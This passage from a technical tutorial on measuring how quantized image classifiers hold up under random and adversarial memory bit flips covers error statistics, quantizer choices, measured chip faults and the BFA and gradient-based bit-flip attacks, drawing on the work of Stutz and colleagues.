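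These margins are wider than necessary, because both networks faced the same 9,000 images. Some images are hard for every network, and they add errors to both sides without affecting the gap. A paired comparison drops the images on which both networks are right or both are wrong. Let b be the share of images that only the first network gets wrong, and c the share that only the second gets wrong. The gap is b − c, and its margin is

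±1.96 × √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ).

At 160 flips, RandBET got about 1,319 images wrong and AdvBET 1,368, a difference of 49. Suppose both networks got the same 1,200 images wrong. Then RandBET alone got 119 wrong and AdvBET alone got 168 wrong. The margin shrinks to ±0.37 points, so chance would be unlikely to produce the gap of 0.54 points. If they shared only 900 errors, the margin would be ±0.65 points and chance could explain the gap. The gap exceeds the margin only if the networks share more than about 1,030 errors.

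The number of errors the networks shared can't be worked out from the published totals. An evaluator can solve this by publishing a list of which images each network classified correctly under attack. For 9,000 images, the list takes about a kilobyte per network, and it lets anyone make the paired comparison with a later network tested on the same images. For bit flips, both searches should also use the same attack examples, so that the attack on one network isn't more effective merely because its 100 images were more informative.

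### Which images to include

Evaluators should fix the subset, like the attack budget, before they run any attack. If the true robust error is 50%, picking the most favourable of ten random subsets of 1,000 images lowers the reported error by about 2.4 points on average. Taking the first 1,000 images, as Stutz, Hein and Schiele did, prevents this selection and lets others repeat the test exactly. This works only if the images are in mixed order, because the first 1,000 in a file sorted by class may all be aeroplanes.

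The balance of classes matters most when the classes differ in robustness. Suppose a network's robust error is 20% on five classes and 80% on the other five. A random sample of 1,000 images gives a margin of error of ±3.1 points, partly because the sample may contain too many images from the harder classes. Taking exactly 100 images from each class removes that source of variation and reduces the margin to ±2.5 points.

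An attacker can also exploit uneven class sizes. If the bit flips make the network give every image the same label, the error is highest when that label is the rarest class. On MNIST, the RQuant network's robust error was 91.08% at every budget that Stutz and colleagues tried. A network that labeled every image a 5 would have the same error on the full MNIST test set, because 5 is the rarest digit and makes up 8.92% of the images.

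A random draw of 100 attack images from ten equally common classes usually includes between 4 and 16 images from each class. But TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so at least half of them would have no images among the 100. The search then gets no direct information about how to damage predictions for those classes.

Researchers also differ on whether to count images that the network gets wrong before any attack. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers require the original image to be classified correctly, while others accept any image whose label the attack changes. For altered inputs, if e is the clean error and s is the attack's success rate on images that the network first got right, then

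robust error = e + (1 − e) × s.

One experiment can therefore yield several figures. For the CIFAR10 network trained on batches in which half the images were altered, Stutz, Hein and Schiele report a robust error of 62.7%. They also report a figure of 47.6%, which leaves the network's original mistakes out of the error count but keeps those images in the total. The difference is roughly the clean error. Removing those images from the total as well gives an attack success rate of about 56%.

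Leaving out the images that a network misclassifies before the attack favours networks with a high clean error. Suppose two networks both have a robust error of 50%, but one has a clean error of 5% and the other 20%. The attack succeeds on 47% of the images that the first network originally got right, but on only 37.5% of those that the second got right. The second network looks more robust, although both make the same number of mistakes under attack. Each network is also scored on a different set of images, which rules out a simple paired comparison. An evaluator could keep only the images that every network gets right, but those are likely to be the easy ones.

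With bit flips the formula needs another term, because the damaged network may correctly label some images that the intact network got wrong:

robust error = clean error + newly wrong − newly right.

On CIFAR10, where clean errors are around 5%, excluding images the network already misclassified makes a modest difference. AdvBET's robust error at 320 flips is 26.22%. If the flips correct none of the original mistakes, about 22% of the originally correct images become wrong.

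On TinyImageNet, scoring only the images that each network originally classified correctly can also erase a difference between networks. At 80 flips, Stutz and colleagues measured robust errors of 54.47% for Clipping and 58.11% for RandBET, but RandBET also had the higher clean error, 42.30% against 37.42%. Assuming the flips don't correct any misclassified images, they spoil 27.2% of Clipping's originally correct predictions and 27.4% of RandBET's. Reporting the robust error over all images alongside the clean error shows readers that RandBET makes more mistakes under attack and that the gap was already there before any bits flipped.

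## Measuring error under random bit errors

At low voltage, each chip has its own set of faulty memory cells, so evaluators simulate many chips by flipping random bits in copies of the network and measuring how many images each copy misclassifies. The simulation is easy to run, but the measured error can vary severalfold depending on how the chip encodes the network's weights and which error patterns the evaluator uses.

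### The procedure

Stutz and colleagues test a network in five steps.

1. Quantize the trained network, which gives the list of bits the chip would store.
2. For every stored bit, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
3. Flip the bit if u is at most p.
4. Convert the damaged integers back to weights, classify the 9,000 evaluation examples with them, and record the robust error.
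5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 error patterns, then report the mean and the standard deviation of the 50 robust errors.

With r_c for the robust error under pattern c, the two reported numbers are

mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r₅₀) / 50

standard deviation: s = √( ((r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r₅₀ − r̄)²) / 49 ).

Each error pattern applies to all 9,000 images, because a real chip would use the same damaged weights for every image. Drawing a new pattern for each image would give the same average in the long run but would not show how test error varies between chips. The full test takes 450,000 predictions for each network and bit error rate.

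In the simulation, a faulty cell returns the wrong bit every time. In real memory, some faulty cells fail only on some reads, and Stutz and colleagues treat permanent failure as the worst case.

The procedure also works for other data on the chip. To simulate errors in intermediate results, Stutz and colleagues flip bits after each block of layers, so new errors enter many times during a single prediction. With 0.5% of these bits flipped, the network from the earlier comparison of weight and input errors had a robust error of 19.83%, about three times its error with 1% of its weight bits flipped. They measured these effects separately, but if a chip keeps its weights, inputs and intermediate results in the same low-voltage memory, all three kinds of error occur at once and the evaluator should simulate them together.

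### Reusing the same random numbers

Stutz and colleagues draw the numbers u once, from fixed random seeds, and reuse them for every bit error rate and every network. For four example bits, this gives:

| Bit | u | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | flips | flips | flips |
| B | 0.008 | intact | flips | flips |
| C | 0.012 | intact | intact | flips |
| D | 0.640 | intact | intact | intact |

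Every bit that flips at a low error rate also flips at all higher rates, which matches how real memory cells behave as the voltage drops. If the evaluator drew new random numbers for each rate, a bit that flipped at 0.5% would have only a 1% chance of flipping at 1%, which would imply that lowering the voltage repairs almost all of the faulty cells.

Testing every network on the same patterns also makes comparisons fairer. At p = 1%, the RQuant network's error varies so much between patterns that the means from two separate sets of 50 would typically differ by about 1.2 points. A rival network tested on its own 50 patterns could by chance look better or worse by that much. Sharing patterns cancels this chance variation to the extent that the same patterns are bad for both networks. Publishing all 50 errors also lets others compare the networks chip by chip. These comparisons require networks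 with the same number of weights and bits per weight, since otherwise the flips land in different places.

However, the results at different rates are not independent. If the 50 patterns happen to be mild, the measured error will be too low at every rate, and the curve may still look smooth. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the test at one rate with new seeds.

### Results on CIFAR10

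The table gives the main results of Stutz and colleagues for 8-bit weights, as percentages. Clipping and RandBET use a weight limit of 0.1 here, and RandBET trains with p = 1%.

| Network | Clean error | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQuant | 4.32 | 11.28 ± 1.47 | 32.05 ± 6 | 68.65 ± 9.23 |
| Clipping | 4.82 | 6.95 ± 0.24 | 8.93 ± 0.46 | 12.22 ± 1.29 |
| RandBET | 4.90 | 6.36 ± 0.17 | 7.41 ± 0.29 | 8.65 ± 0.37 |

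At a bit error rate of 1%, the weight limit removes most of the increase in error, and training with random bit errors lowers error by another 1.5 points. The benefit of that training grows with the bit error rate, from 0.6 points at 0.5% to 3.6 points at 1.5%.

Robust error depends on the weight limit as well as the training method. The Clipping network with 7.18% error at p = 1%, in the earlier comparison with adversarial flips, had a limit of 0.05. This tighter limit gives it a slightly lower robust error than the RandBET network with a limit of 0.1, although it never trained on bit errors. Its clean error is higher, at 5.44%. A fair test of random error training has to compare networks with the same limit, as the table does.

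A chip designer can use such a table to choose a voltage. According to Stutz and colleagues, tolerating a bit error rate of about 0.5% saves roughly 25% of the memory energy, and tolerating 1% saves 30%. Going from 0.5% to 1% raises the RandBET network's error by about one percentage point.

The number after each ± is the standard deviation across error patterns. It measures how much the error varies between chips, not the margin of error on the mean. A small standard deviation can mean that a network fails consistently. One of the less robust networks in the next table has a standard deviation of only 0.49 because almost every pattern reduces its accuracy to chance.

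### The quantizer changes the result

The same network design can be robust or useless depending on how the chip turns weights into bits. Stutz and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network under each of five 8-bit quantization schemes and tested them at p = 0.5%. Each row below makes one change to the scheme in the row above it.

| Quantizer | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network, signed integers, truncation | 4.63% | 90.71% ± 0.49 |
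| Separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 24.76% ± 4.71 |
| Ranges no longer centred on zero | 4.36% | 40.78% ± 7.56 |
| Unsigned integers | 4.42% | 17.00% ± 2.77 |
| Rounding to the nearest step (RQuant) | 4.32% | 11.28% ± 1.47 |

The clean errors differ by at most 0.31 points, so a designer who measures only clean accuracy cannot tell that one of these networks will fail. Rounding instead of truncating lowers the robust error from 17.00% to 11.28% but lowers the clean error by only 0.1 points.

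At p = 2.5%, rounding reduces the average error in an 8-bit weight by only 2%. Stutz and colleagues suggest that a network learns to compensate for truncation during training, and that bit errors magnify the remaining inaccuracies at test time. Rounding has a much larger effect with 4-bit weights. With a weight limit of 0.1, flipping 0.05% of a 4-bit network's bits raises its error from 5.81% to 90.40% with truncation, but only from 5.29% to 5.75% with rounding.

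The benefit of unsigned integers is harder to explain. Stutz and colleagues argue that when the range isn't centred on zero, the sign bit of a signed integer doesn't match the sign of the weight, so flipping it makes less sense. But flipping the highest bit moves a weight by about half its range in either encoding, so the size of the shift can't explain the difference. The researchers also trained a separate network for each scheme, so some of the gap may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

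Because these effects are hard to predict, evaluators should report the robust error along with the whole quantizer, including its number of bits, range, integer encoding and rounding rule. They should also say which parameters they quantized and exposed to flips. Stutz and colleagues include every parameter, even the small ones that rescale intermediate results.

The type of rescaling layer can also change the robust error. Batch normalization, a common type, adjusts intermediate results using averages recorded during training. Group normalization, which the main experiments use, computes its averages separately for each image. At p = 0.5%, replacing group normalization with batch normalization raised the robust error from 11.28% to 52.52%, even though the clean error fell from 4.32% to 3.83%. This is probably because the recorded averages no longer match the network's intermediate results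 once bit errors change its weights. When Stutz and colleagues recomputed the averages from each batch of test images, the same batch-normalized network's robust error dropped to 9.63%.

An evaluator could therefore report 52.52% or 9.63% for the same network, depending on a software setting. The right setting is the one the finished product will use. For example, a chip that classifies one image at a time has no batch from which to compute new averages.

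### Error patterns the network has not seen

Some designers measure which memory cells fail on a particular chip and train the network to work around them. Stutz and colleagues tested this approach by training a network with a weight limit of 0.15 on one fixed pattern that flipped 2.5% of the bits. Its robust error was 7.41% on that pattern and 61.59% on new random patterns at the same rate. Testing only on the training pattern would have hidden the much higher error to expect on other chips.

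The earlier test on a subset of the training flips showed that such a network might not work on that chip at every voltage either. The effect was much larger for a network that the researchers trained on faults measured in real memory, using only the cells that failed every time. Its error was 10.76% with 0.63% of its bits faulty, but rose to 85.84% when the researchers raised the voltage, which left only about 0.1% of the bits faulty.

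The jump from 7.41% to 61.59% exaggerates the harm from training on a fixed pattern. Stutz and colleagues report that a network trained on random patterns at p = 2.5% had an error of only 8.63% at that rate, but it had a much tighter weight limit of 0.025. Another network, trained on random errors at p = 1% with the same limit of 0.15 as the fixed-pattern network, had an error of 64.97% at p = 2.5%, slightly worse than the fixed-pattern network's. Much of the failure at 2.5% may therefore come from the loose weight limit.

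The comparison at p = 1% is more informative, because the weight limit is the same for all three networks:

| Training, with a weight limit of 0.15 | Robust error on random patterns, p = 1% |
|---|---|
| No bit errors | 13.08% |
| One fixed pattern, p = 2.5% | 12.09% |
| New random patterns, p = 1% | 8.63% |

Training on one pattern gave almost no protection on other chips, while training on many patterns removed about a third of the error. The two trained networks were exposed to different error rates, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

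Networks must be tested on bit-error patterns that were not used in training. RandBET draws new flips at every training step, so the network cannot memorize a pattern. Fixed test seeds are useful for comparing networks, but the results can be misleading if someone also uses those seeds in training. Evaluators should use one set of seeds for training, another for choosing settings such as the weight limit, and a third for the final test.

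### Tests on measured chips

Even new random patterns may not resemble the faults in real memory. Stutz and colleagues therefore tested their networks on error maps from three real chips. Each map records how often each cell fails at a given voltage. They placed the weights in memory one after another, repeated the test with different starting positions, and averaged the results. In the table below, Clipping and RandBET use a weight limit of 0.05, and RandBET was trained with p = 1.5%.

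| Chip and share of bits with errors | RQuant | Clipping | RandBET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, about 0.86% | 23.57% | 7.17% | 7.04% |
| Chip 1, about 2.7% | 89.84% | 10.50% | 9.37% |
| Chip 2, about 1% | 74.00% | 10.02% | 9.00% |
| Chip 3, about 0.5% | 80.49% | 11.88% | 12.44% |

The bit errors on chip 1 are scattered much like the simulated ones, and the results agree with the simulation: RQuant's error of 23.57% falls between its errors at simulated bit error rates of p = 0.5% and p = 1%. Errors on chips 2 and 3 are far higher than in simulation. On chip 3, RQuant has an error of 80.49%, compared with 11.28% in simulation at p = 0.5%. Inaccuracy in the measured bit error rate can't explain the gap, since the simulated error is only 32.05% even at p = 1%.

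On chip 2, the errors line up along columns of the memory. Each row of the map has 128 cells, which hold 16 weights of 8 bits, so a faulty column affects the same bit position in every sixteenth weight. If every cell in one column flips, 0.78% of all bits change. If that column holds highest bits, the flips change the highest bit in 6.25% of the weights, whereas random errors at the same rate would do so in only 0.78%. If it holds lowest bits, the network will hardly be affected. The effect depends on where the first weight sits in memory, so the researchers tried several starting positions.

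The average over starting positions can hide this dependence. In the example, one starting position in eight puts highest bits in the faulty column, and a manufacturer who used that layout would get much worse results than the average. Evaluators should also report the error for the worst starting position, or for the actual one if the chip's memory layout is already fixed.

Chip 2 also violates the simulation's assumption that flips from 0 to 1 are as common as flips from 1 to 0. At an error rate of about 1%, Stutz and colleagues found more than four times as many flips from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0. They do not separate the effect of this imbalance from that of the columns.

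Results on the measured chips nonetheless support the main conclusion from the simulations, that limiting the weights protects the network. With Clipping or RandBET, error stayed below 13% on all three chips. RandBET's small advantage over Clipping is less certain. On chip 3 its error was 0.56 points higher than Clipping's, a difference that could come from the choice of test images. The best network on these chips was trained with random bit errors at p = 2% and a separate weight limit for each layer. Its error was 7.34% on chip 2 and 8.63% on chip 3, compared with 6.12% under simulated bit errors at p = 1%.

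Three chips are too few to estimate how common such layouts of faults are. Testing many starting positions on one chip doesn't help, because all of them share the same faulty columns. Even the larger maps cover only about a million cells, so a network with 44 million bits has to reuse the same map about 42 times. A designer without measured chips can at least add simulated patterns in which whole columns fail.

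Real chips also differ in how many errors they have at a given voltage. The published relationship between voltage and error rate is an average over 32 memory arrays, whereas the simulation gives every chip the same error rate p. Suppose half the chips have an error rate of 0.5% and half 1.5%. The average rate is still 1%, but RQuant's mean robust error becomes 40.0% instead of 32.05%, because robust error rises more at 1.5% than it falls at 0.5%. RandBET's mean rises only from 7.41% to 7.51%.

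### How precise the mean is

A mean from 50 simulated chips would change somewhat with another 50. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patterns. For RandBET at p = 1%, it is

0.29 / √50 = 0.04 points.

The choice of evaluation examples adds its own uncertainty. By the formula for test subsets in the previous section, without the factor of 1.96, it is at most about 0.28 points for 9,000 images. The two standard errors for all three networks are:

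| Network, p = 1% | Standard error from 50 patterns | Standard error from 9,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| RQuant | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Clipping | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| RandBET | 0.04 | 0.28 |

For RandBET, increasing the number of patterns from 50 to 1,000 leaves the combined standard error at about 0.28 points, because nearly all of it comes from the images. For RQuant, the patterns contribute more than the images, and an evaluator would need about 150 patterns to make the two contributions equal. The right number of patterns for estimating a mean therefore depends on the network, and an evaluator can work it out after a short trial run.

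Stutz and colleagues checked their means by repeating the test with a million patterns instead of 50. Mean error changed little, from 32.05% to 31.97% for RQuant and from 6.71% to 6.73% for a RandBET network with a weight limit of 0.05. The estimates of spread were less reliable. The RandBET network's standard deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.15 points, so the smaller test had understated the variation between chips by about a quarter.

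### A guarantee that needs far more patterns

Standard errors are approximations, and they can be badly wrong if a few rare chips have very high errors that the sample missed. The bound from the previous section, Proposition 1 of Stutz and colleagues, avoids this weakness because it holds however the errors vary between chips. Let n be the number of test images, l the number of error patterns, and δ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

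true mean error < measured mean error + √( ln((n + 1)/δ) / n ) × (√l + √n) / √l.

The bound requires the evaluator to draw the images and the patterns independently. The first part of the proof limits how far each image's average over l patterns can be from its true failure rate, for all n images at once. The second part limits how far the average over n images can be from the average over all possible images. The margin in the formula comes from dividing the allowed error between the two parts.

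At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01. (Stutz and colleagues print δ = 0.99, but their published margins require 0.01.) The formula gives these margins:

| Error patterns | Test images | Margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4.1 points |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 7.6 points |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 16 points |
| 50 | 9,000 | 56 points |

At the standard test size, shown in the last row, the proposition guarantees only that RandBET's true mean error is below about 64%, which is of no use to a designer who measured 7.41%. The million-pattern test gives a meaningful guarantee but requires ten billion predictions.

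The bound is looser than necessary. An evaluator can treat the robust error under each pattern as a single number between 0 and 1 and apply Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the 50 patterns and once to the 9,000 images. The inequality is a standard limit on how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. Using it this way avoids covering every image separately and reduces the margin from 56 points to about 25.

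No proof can give a much smaller margin without assuming something about how chips vary. Suppose 8.8% of chips had an error of 90% and the rest had 7.4%. The true mean would be 14.7%, but a sample of 50 chips would contain none of the bad ones about 1% of the time, and the evaluator would measure 7.4%. A guarantee at 99% confidence has to allow for this, so its margin at this sample size can't be smaller than about 7 percentage points.

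### When the mean misleads

The mean is the right figure for someone who cares about the total number of mistakes across many chips, but it is less useful to a customer who owns one chip. Suppose every type A chip has an error of 10%, while 95% of type B chips have an error of 6% and the other 5% have an error of 86%. Both types have a mean of 10%, but one type B customer in twenty gets a chip that is wrong on most inputs. A sample of 50 simulated type B chips also has a 7.7% chance of including none of the bad ones, in which case the evaluator would report a mean of 6% with no variation between chips.

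To measure this risk, an evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as a failed chip, for example one with a robust error above 10%. If q is the share of all chips that fail, the chance that 50 random chips all pass is (1 − q)^50, which is 5% when q is 5.8%. So if none of 50 simulated chips fails, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of all chips would fail.

This limit applies to RandBET's result at p = 1%. With 50 values, a mean of 7.41% and a standard deviation of 0.29 points, no single value can be above about 9.5%, so all 50 simulated chips stayed within the 10% error limit. Taken alone, 50 passes out of 50 are still compatible with 58,000 failures in a production run of a million chips.

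Ruling out rarer failures takes many more patterns. If all of them pass, the numbers required at 95% confidence are:

| Largest share of chips that could still fail | Patterns needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Testing 2,995 patterns is feasible for a small network. With 9,000 images per pattern, the test requires about 27 million predictions, less than 0.3% of the number in the million-pattern test.

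Stutz and colleagues published only the means and standard deviations from that larger test, but these are enough to put an upper limit on the share of bad chips. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a share 1/(1 + k²) of any set of values can be k or more standard deviations above the mean. The RandBET network with a weight limit of 0.05 had a mean error of 6.73% and a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. An error of 10% is about 22 standard deviations above that mean, so at most about 0.2% of the million patterns can have reached it. For RQuant, the same calculation shows only that at most 11% of the patterns gave an error above 50%. Publishing a few quantiles of the million results would have narrowed this down without further testing.

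A quantile is the error that a stated share of chips does not exceed. For example, if the 99% quantile is 12%, 99 chips in 100 have an error of 12% or less. Evaluators should report quantiles whenever each chip has to meet a specification. The appropriate quantile depends on what happens to chips that fail. A manufacturer who tests every chip before sale can discard the failures or run them at a higher voltage, so a 1% failure rate costs little. If nobody tests the chips individually, the failing 1% reach customers, and in a medical device or a car even 0.1% may be too many.

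Fifty patterns are too few to estimate a high quantile directly, but the worst result in a slightly larger sample gives an upper limit. With 59 patterns, an evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of chips have an error no higher than the worst in the sample. With 299, the same holds for 99% of chips. These limits apply only to chips that match the simulation, which excludes memory with faulty columns like chip 2's.

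The error under the worst pattern is also worth reporting when a single bad chip could do serious harm, as long as the evaluator states the number of patterns tested. Testing more patterns makes it more likely that one will be bad, so the worst of 50 isn't comparable to the worst of a million. If RQuant's errors at p = 1% followed a bell curve, the worst error would typically be about 46% among 50 patterns and about 63% among a million. Both are far below the 91.18% that an attacker can cause with 160 chosen flips.

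## Searching for the most damaging bit flips

An attacker searches for the most damaging bit flips, so an evaluator has to search just as hard. The result depends heavily on the search. Stutz and colleagues attacked the RQuant network on CIFAR10 with a budget of 320 flips and measured a robust error of 8.54% with one setting of their attack and 91.18% with another.

### Why the search is hard

The number of ways to choose 320 of the CIFAR10 network's bits has about 1,780 digits, so testing every combination is infeasible. Testing each bit separately would be feasible but wouldn't be enough to find the most damaging combination, because flips interact. Two flips can cancel each other out, and two flips that do little separately can together make the network mislabel many images.

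Using the gradient to find damaging bit flips takes little compute, but the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a weight. Flipping a high-order bit changes the weight a lot, so the gradient at the old value may poorly predict the loss at the new one.

An attacker hardly needs to search for damaging bit flips in a floating-point network. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found that flipping the highest exponent bit of a single randomly chosen weight could make ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, useless. When the same network had 8-bit weights, 100 random flips lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point. But 13 flips chosen by their search method, BFA, lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

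### Adding flips step by step

BFA starts by estimating how much each bit matters. The slope of the loss for a bit is

slope for the bit = slope for the weight × value of the bit × Δ,

where Δ is the quantization step and the value of the bit is −128 for the highest bit, 64 for the next, and so on down to 1.

The weight from the first table is stored as 63 (00111111) with a step of 1/127. If the loss rises by 2 for every unit added to the weight, the slope for the highest bit is 2 × (−128)/127, or about −2.02. That bit is 0, and changing it to 1 should lower the loss by about 2.02, so the attack does not flip it. The second-highest bit is also 0, but its slope is about 1.01, so changing it to 1 should raise the loss by about that much.

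The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Run a sample of images through the network and compute the slope for every bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the steepest slope and flip it if that should raise the loss. Measure the actual loss, then restore the bit.
3. Compare the measured losses, and make the flip permanent in the layer where the loss was highest.
4. Start again with the damaged network.

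Measuring the loss after actually flipping a bit corrects some of the errors in the gradient-based estimate. But the method compares only one candidate per layer and chooses each flip for its immediate effect, so it can miss flips that do damage only in combination. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) describes a version that tries two or more flips together when no single flip raises the loss.

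BFA can also reverse an earlier flip. In one run, Rakin and colleagues counted 23 flips but only 21 changed bits. An attack budget limits the number of changed bits, so an evaluator should compare the final weights with the original ones instead of counting flips.

The attack needs no correct labels, because it pushes the network away from its own original answers, but its success depends on the sample of images. For an 8-bit ResNet-32 on CIFAR10, five runs with different samples of 128 images needed 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips to bring accuracy below 11%. An evaluator who saw only the 31-flip run would think the network almost four times as robust as the 8-flip run shows.

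### Changing many weights at once

The attack of Stutz and colleagues moves all the weights along the gradient, then projects back to at most ε flips, as described earlier. Unlike BFA, it can replace many of its flips in a single iteration. It also needs several additions to work well:

- **Random starting flips.** The attack first flips a random number of bits between 0 and ε. Starting from the intact network works badly because its loss is close to zero, and always starting with ε flips caused difficulties in the first few iterations.
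- **A floating-point copy of the weights.** The copy accumulates every gradient step, so several steps that are each too small to flip a bit can add up to a flip.
- **Gradient normalization.** The attack divides each layer's gradient by its largest entry. With a step size of 1, the most sensitive weight in each layer then moves by 1, which is ten times the whole range of weights in the Clipping network. Small gradients can therefore still flip bits.
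- **Momentum.** Each step includes part of the previous one, which helps the attack to keep moving in a useful direction.
- **Keeping the best result.** The attack returns the weights from the iteration with the highest loss, which may not be the last.

BFA takes one to two seconds per iteration, several times as long as the gradient attack, probably because it measures the loss separately for a candidate flip in each layer.

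### What a weaker search hides

Stutz and colleagues ran both attacks on the same networks and measured these robust errors on CIFAR10:

| Network | BFA, 320 flips | Gradient attack, 320 flips | BFA, 640 flips | Gradient attack, 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQuant | 89.01% | 91.18% | 90.10% | 91.18% |
| Clipping | 24.96% | 60.76% | 49.56% | 83.93% |
| AdvBET | 15.53% | 26.22% | 25.91% | 77.43% |

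Both attacks break RQuant at these budgets, but their results differ much more on the two networks that have some protection. With 640 flips, AdvBET still classifies about three in four images correctly under BFA but fewer than one in four under the gradient attack, so an evaluator who used only BFA would overestimate its robustness.

The weaker search also distorts comparisons between networks. At 640 flips, AdvBET leads Clipping by 23.7 points under BFA but only 6.5 under the gradient attack. At 320 flips, BFA instead understates the lead, giving 9.4 points compared with 34.5 under the gradient attack, so adding a fixed amount to BFA's results would not correct the comparison.

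The comparison is not entirely fair to BFA, which had five restarts for each budget against 80 for the gradient attack and used its own quantizer. It also made five flips per iteration instead of the default one, so it recomputed its gradients only 64 times to reach 320 flips. With one flip per iteration, a run would take about 5 to 11 minutes, so an evaluator can easily use the default setting.

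These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Five restarts of the gradient attack, aimed only at Clipping's first layer, were enough to reach 52.57%. The quantizer is also unlikely to matter much for this network. BFA's quantizer uses ranges centred on zero. Under random bit errors at p = 1%, networks with the same weight limit had an error rate of 7.31% with centred ranges and 7.18% with RQuant's.

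### Changing the objective and the layer

The plainest version of the gradient attack, which is untargeted and may flip bits in any layer, did less damage than BFA. With 320 flips, it reached 8.54% on RQuant, 24.04% on Clipping and 10.01% on AdvBET, all below BFA's results. The gradient attack's advantage comes from changing what it optimizes and which layers it attacks.

A targeted attack chooses one label t and looks for the flips that

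minimize the sum of L(f(x; w′), t) over the attack examples.

A targeted search stays within the same threat model, because the evaluator still scores the damaged network against the correct labels, and an attacker who only wants to cause errors can look for them this way. Stutz and colleagues tried all ten labels as targets and restricted the flips to different layers. The table gives the highest robust errors they found with 320 flips, untargeted before the slash and targeted after it.

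| Layers under attack | RQuant | Clipping | AdvBET |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.54% / 91.18% | 24.04% / 35.20% | 10.01% / 20.20% |
| Last only | 90.68% / 91.18% | 23.67% / 35.86% | 25.70% / 26.22% |
| First convolutional only | 86.28% / 89.06% | 52.57% / 60.76% | 8.84% / 12.33% |
| First and last | 90.68% / 91.18% | 25.27% / 35.86% | 8.91% / 25.47% |
| All except first and last | 6.73% / 7.46% | 5.80% / 5.61% | 5.82% / 6.18% |

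RQuant is the least robust of the three networks, but an evaluator who ran only the untargeted attack on all layers would rank it as the most robust. Other attacks with the same number of flips can make it useless.

Testing with only the untargeted attack could also make bigger networks seem more resistant to bit flips. With normal training and 320 flips, the untargeted attack on all layers reached 61.34% on a network with about 1 million weights, 46.96% on one with 1.3 million and 8.54% on the one with 5.5 million. The targeted attack reached more than 91% on all three.

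#### Why a target helps

The difference probably comes from how the loss reacts to a confident network. Let p_k be the probability that the network gives to label k. The loss depends on the network's output score for each label, and its slope is

for the label in the loss: p_k − 1

for every other label: p_k.

An untargeted attack uses the correct label in the loss. If the network gives that label a probability of 97%, the slope is only −0.03, so the image contributes little to the gradient. The few images that the network classifies with low confidence then largely determine the attack's direction. Normalization makes the steps larger but doesn't change this imbalance.

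In a targeted attack, the label in the loss is t, which usually starts with a probability near zero, so the loss's slope for t is close to −1 for almost every image. The attack also pushes all the images towards the same label. In an untargeted attack, one image may move towards "ship" and another towards "frog", and the weight changes that help with one may hinder the other. The untargeted attack's failure on RQuant resembles gradient masking, although nobody designed RQuant to hide its gradients.

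Targeted attacks can do less damage than untargeted ones. On MNIST, Stutz and colleagues raised Clipping's error to 10.77% with an untargeted attack on the last layer, but only to 0.72% with a targeted one. (The budget was 80 or 160 flips; the paper's tables are inconsistent.) The choice of layers also matters. With the same budget, a targeted attack on all layers of RQuant raised its error to only 0.51%, while the same attack on the last layer alone raised it to 91.08%, a difference that varying only the objective would have missed.

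#### Why fewer layers can give a better attack

Clipping's error was 35.20% when the attack searched all layers, but 60.76% when it searched only the first convolutional layer. The search over all layers could also have found those first-layer bit flips, so it missed at least 25.6 percentage points of error.

An evaluator can test any search by checking that it does no less damage when it can use more layers, just as it should do no less damage with a larger budget. For instance, the untargeted attack on AdvBET did worse with more layers to search, reaching 25.70% in the last layer but only 8.91% when it could also use the first.

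Normalization may be part of the reason. It scales every layer's largest gradient to the same size, so the attack moves the weight with the largest gradient as far in an unimportant layer as in a critical one. The projection then keeps the largest weight changes, whatever their effect on the loss, and may use many of the allowed flips on layers where they do little harm.

Based on the network's dimensions, the two vulnerable layers together hold less than 0.1% of its weights, with about 1,700 in the first layer and 2,600 in the last. An attack limited to 320 flips can therefore change nearly a fifth of the weights in the first layer, and everything the network computes afterwards depends on that layer's output. The last layer directly affects the answer because it produces the scores for the ten labels.

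Attacks on all the other layers barely raised the error, but this doesn't prove that those layers are safe. When Stutz and colleagues halved the width of each layer, the same kind of attack on RQuant's other layers raised the error to 53.96%.

The weakest layer also differs between networks. Training with AdvBET reduced the error from attacks on the first layer to 12.33%, but attacking the last layer still produced an error of 26.22%. An evaluator who attacked only the first layer, because it was the weakest with Clipping, would report less than half of the error that Stutz and colleagues found.

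Evaluators should therefore vary the objective and the layer for every network, and report the highest error from any combination. A thorough search would also attack each layer separately. The CIFAR10 network has 14 convolutional and fully connected layers, so one untargeted run and ten targeted runs on each would take less than an hour.

### The binary network: 541 flips, then 35

Evaluators can overestimate robustness if they test only one attack objective, as happened with the binary-weight defence mentioned earlier. Binary weights prevent an attacker from turning a small weight into a huge one by flipping its highest bit. He, Rakin and colleagues proposed the defence in 2020 and tested it with the untargeted BFA, which needed 541 flips. According to Stutz and colleagues, the later attack that needed only 35 was a targeted version of BFA. The network had not changed, so the first attack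 needed more flips because its search was weaker.

*T-BFA* (2020), which introduced the targeted version, gives more general evidence. Pushing all classes towards one label reduced a network's accuracy to 10% with about a seventh as many flips as untargeted BFA needed. The paper also tested redirecting images of one class to another. Against binary networks, this variant succeeded on more than 97% of the images with at most tens of flips. That was about five times as many as it needed against an undefended network, so binary weights offer some protection, but much less than the figure of 541 suggests.

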